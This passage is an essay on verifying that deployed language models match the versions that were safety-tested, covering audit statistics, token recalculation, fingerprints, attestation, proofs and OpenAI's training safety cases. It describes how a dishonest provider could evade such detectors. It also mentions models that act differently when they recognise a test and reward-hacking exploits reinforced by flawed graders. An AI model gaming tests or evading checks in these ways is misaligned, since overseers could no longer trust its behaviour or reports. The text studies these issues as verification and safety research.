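An impact analysis for a served model could sort changes by what they can affect. New weights or a new system prompt would need new safety tests, and a new compiler would need a token comparison on the hardware that uses it. The analysis also has to cover which configurations will receive more traffic, not just which code has changed, because a load-balancing change turned a small routing fault at Anthropic into a large one.

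EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants how they will detect degraded performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A model provider has an advantage because it can store the request, the seed and the answer, and recalculate the scores later on a trusted machine. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day and rechecks one in 10,000. A fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests would appear in about eight of the 1,000 daily checks. A program can run these checks without an employee reading the conversations, which would avoid part of the privacy problem that slowed Anthropic's engineers. The provider still has to keep the text until the check is done.

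### Statistical tests by outsiders

Customers cannot see any of this, and a provider could save money by serving a smaller or more heavily quantized model than it advertises. One way to check is to collect many answers from the service and many from a trusted copy of the model, and compare the two collections. If *k* measures how similar two answers are, the tester calculates

*D* = mean *k*(ref, ref′) + mean *k*(API, API′) − 2 · mean *k*(ref, API)

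Here "ref" is an answer from the trusted copy and "API" is one from the service. *D* is close to zero when answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues introduced a test of this kind and found that a third of the Llama services they audited deviated from the released weights.

Another test, by Zhu and colleagues, typically draws 100 answers from the trusted copy for each prompt and ranks the service's answer among them. If both run the same model, every rank should be equally common. The test could not reliably recognize 8-bit models. *One Token Is Enough* uses the biases that models show when prompted to pick something at random, such as a number. These biases differ between models, and each sample requires only one token.

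These tests can show that two distributions differ, but not why. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that they compare the service with a single reference configuration, so an honest provider that changes its system prompt or sampling settings can appear to be cheating. A dishonest provider can also avoid detection. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider that quantized its model and then adjusted the temperature until the average probability of its tokens matched the original model's. Detectors based on that average did little better than chance.

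### Recalculating tokens

A shared random seed leaves the provider much less freedom. Many engines choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the largest total:

token = argmax (*ℓᵢ* + *T* · *gᵢ*)

Here *ℓᵢ* is the logit of token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is the noise determined by the seed. Suppose "know" has a logit of 2.00 and noise of 0.10, while "have" has 1.90 and 0.40. At temperature 1 the totals are 2.10 and 2.30, so the engine must return "have". A rounding difference of 0.02 would not change the result. If the provider returned "know", the verifier would record a gap of 0.20 and average it with the gaps at other positions.

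In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly without deterministic routines. Their method, Token-DiFR, separated 4-bit models from correctly served ones almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method was less sensitive when the baseline included several types of GPU. With that mixed baseline, the standard score for the 30-billion-weight Qwen model missed a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 and a bug that occasionally picked one of the top two tokens at random. A score that gave more weight to rare large gaps detected both.

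An outsider can use the method today on an open-weight model by requesting answers at temperature zero, where the seed does not matter. But a dishonest provider could serve the correct model only at temperature zero. Checking ordinary traffic requires the provider to accept a seed and disclose its sampling procedure. The checker also needs the weights, so customers of a closed model cannot do it.

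### Fingerprints of the calculation

The provider can also send a short record of the model's internal values. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 128 largest values of the last hidden layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values less. In 2,000 queries to a Llama model, 99.5 per cent of the top 128 values had the same binary exponent when recalculated, compared with 91.5 per cent of all 4,096 values.

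TOPLOC encodes the values and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. For 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each to a 70-billion-weight model, these records would take about 3.3 gigabytes, compared with 6.7 terabytes for the full last layer.

Ong and colleagues report that their method, TOPLOC, caught every change of model, prompt or precision in their tests. Karvonen and colleagues dispute the precision result, saying that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization. Their own fingerprint, a random projection of the model's internal values, needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights.

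A fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write any answer, run it through the right model and send a valid fingerprint. This would not save money, since the provider still has to run the expensive model, but it would let someone tamper with the content.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in use. Computers that the organizers did not control generated answers for a reinforcement learning run, and validators checked them up to 100 times faster than the computers produced them. The validators can check a random sample, because the operators do not know which batches it will include. If cheating saves an amount *s* per batch, the validators check a fraction *q*, and a cheat who is caught loses *F*, cheating does not pay when

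*qF* > *s*

If 1 per cent of batches are checked, the loss from being caught has to be more than 100 times the saving from cheating. This deters people who want to save money, but not necessarily someone who wants to corrupt the model.

### Attestation, signatures and proofs

Hardware attestation shifts trust to the chip. A processor measures the software it loads and signs the result with a secret key from its manufacturer, and the customer checks the signature. According to *One Token Is Enough*, Cai and colleagues' finding that harmless variation defeats simple output comparisons motivated such proposals. Attestation identifies the program but does not test it, so a server with Anthropic's compiler fault could have produced a valid attestation of the faulty program.

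A developer can also sign the file of weights, which lets a host confirm that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't show what the host then does with the file. Quantization changes the file, so the developer would have to sign each quantized version separately. Signing is more useful when combined with attestation, if the attested program loads only signed weights.

A zero-knowledge proof can verify the output of a closed model. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that those weights produced the answer. These proofs have been too slow for practical use. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, zkLLM needed 986 seconds for one stage and 803 for another, which Ong and colleagues extrapolate to about 23 and 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. A 2025 system needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model about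 half that size, or 61 days for an answer of the same length. Newer systems may be faster. Most such proofs also require converting the model to a special arithmetic form, so they verify the converted model rather than the one a fast engine would run.

Checking only a small share of answers lowers the average overhead per answer. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply verifiable computation to a small share of requests, without trusted hardware or access to the model's internals. They report that this reduces throughput by less than 1 per cent and reliably detects dishonest execution. If a provider degrades 10 per cent of its answers, 29 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one degraded answer.

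| Method | What a pass supports | Main cost | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The answers resemble the stated model's | Many queries | That test queries get normal treatment |
| Recalculated tokens | The stated model and settings produced the sampled answers, within a tolerance | One pass through the model per answer, plus access to weights and seeds | The reference implementation |
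| Fingerprints | The stated model processed the text | The same pass, plus a few bytes per token | The reference, and the provider's sampling |
| Attestation | A genuine chip loaded a particular program | Suitable chips and a known program | The chip maker and the program's reviewers |
| Signed weights | The file is the one the developer signed | Very little | The host that loads it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced the answer | Days per long answer in the 2024–25 systems | The link between the commitment and the model that evaluators tested |

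None of these methods shows that a model is safe. A model that gives dangerous advice would pass them all if the provider served it exactly as specified.

### Objections

Safety test results apply to users only if users get the tested model or one close to it. Implementation faults can be much larger than ordinary rounding errors, and they are among the few problems that can be tested with little effort against a known reference. A provider with weak safety tests should still improve those first, because a shift of a tenth of a nat from rounding hardly matters if nobody knows whether the model would deceive its users.

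Providers also release changes too often for an aviation process. A server that produces 2,000 tokens a second would need about 16 minutes to generate one configuration's 3,750 answers, and the configurations can run in parallel, so computing time is not the obstacle. Written analysis by people is slower and would have to be limited to changes that automatic comparison cannot cover, such as the removal of an old workaround. Providers do accept some delay for safety. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

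Deterministic serving is slower, which is a good reason not to require it for all traffic. Verification is still possible without that requirement, because Token-DiFR works with ordinary fast routines, though only within a tolerance. A provider can keep a deterministic mode for the reference and for investigating faults.

The lack of a requirement is the most serious difficulty. Engineers verify a sign detector against a stated detection rate, but no one can write down the correct answer to every question a chatbot might receive. The tested model can serve as the requirement for fidelity, since its token scores define what the served version should compute. This doesn't establish how much difference is acceptable, but providers could write narrower requirements that do. For example, on 10,000 harmful requests, the served version might be allowed to comply with at most ten that the tested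 version refused. Such a rule would catch a shift in refusals that leaves average accuracy unchanged, but someone would have to justify the limit of ten.

### Do the training tools matter more?

The argument for exempting a training framework from qualification depends on tests of the finished model. Those tests cover a much smaller share of a language model's possible behavior than of a sign detector's. The language model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI now recommends that developers track this during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

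In reinforcement learning, the grader's scores for the model's answers determine what the model learns to do. If the grader wrongly rewards an exploit in one task in 1,000, a run with a million tasks can reinforce the exploit up to 1,000 times. The finished model might use the exploit only in situations that no test includes. This makes the graders and training tasks better candidates for qualification than the numerical libraries, whose accidental faults are more likely to make the model worse in general. The graders and tasks are also much smaller than a framework, so people can review them and test them on examples with known scores.

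OpenAI's guidelines take some steps in this direction. They call for automated and manual reviews of the training data and for adjusting graders to penalize exploits. AI agents would find and repair flawed training tasks. Under EASA's rule for aviation tools, such an agent would need qualification if people relied on its repairs without fully checking them.

### What safety cases and laws cover

These guidelines come from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI wants documentation of this kind before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

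Bu (卜) describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The safety case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the argument, and any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem could invalidate the case, the company has to start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

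The last rule resembles an impact analysis, but it concerns a model that misbehaves or escapes during training. Neither Bu nor The Indian Express mentions a check that the served model computes what the trained model did. The guidelines explicitly exclude internal and external deployment, so they don't cover conversion and serving faults. In November, OpenAI described separate safety reviews before internal and external deployment, which would be a natural place to check the served model against the trained one.

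The legal frameworks focus on severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, applies to catastrophic and systemic risks from deployed models and, in some cases, internal ones. A serving fault that disabled a safeguard against such a risk could fall under the framework, but one that made a model write bad code for a month probably would not. The EU's code of practice requires new assessments after some changes, but its examples do not mention numerical precision.

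Outside auditors are gaining the access that fidelity checks on closed models would need. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which assessors can receive checkpoints and source code when an evaluation needs them. He argues that this falls short of the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. This access could still be enough for assessors to recalculate a sample of a closed model's served tokens, which customers cannot do. However, the initial assessments focus on training and internal use, not on what customers receive.
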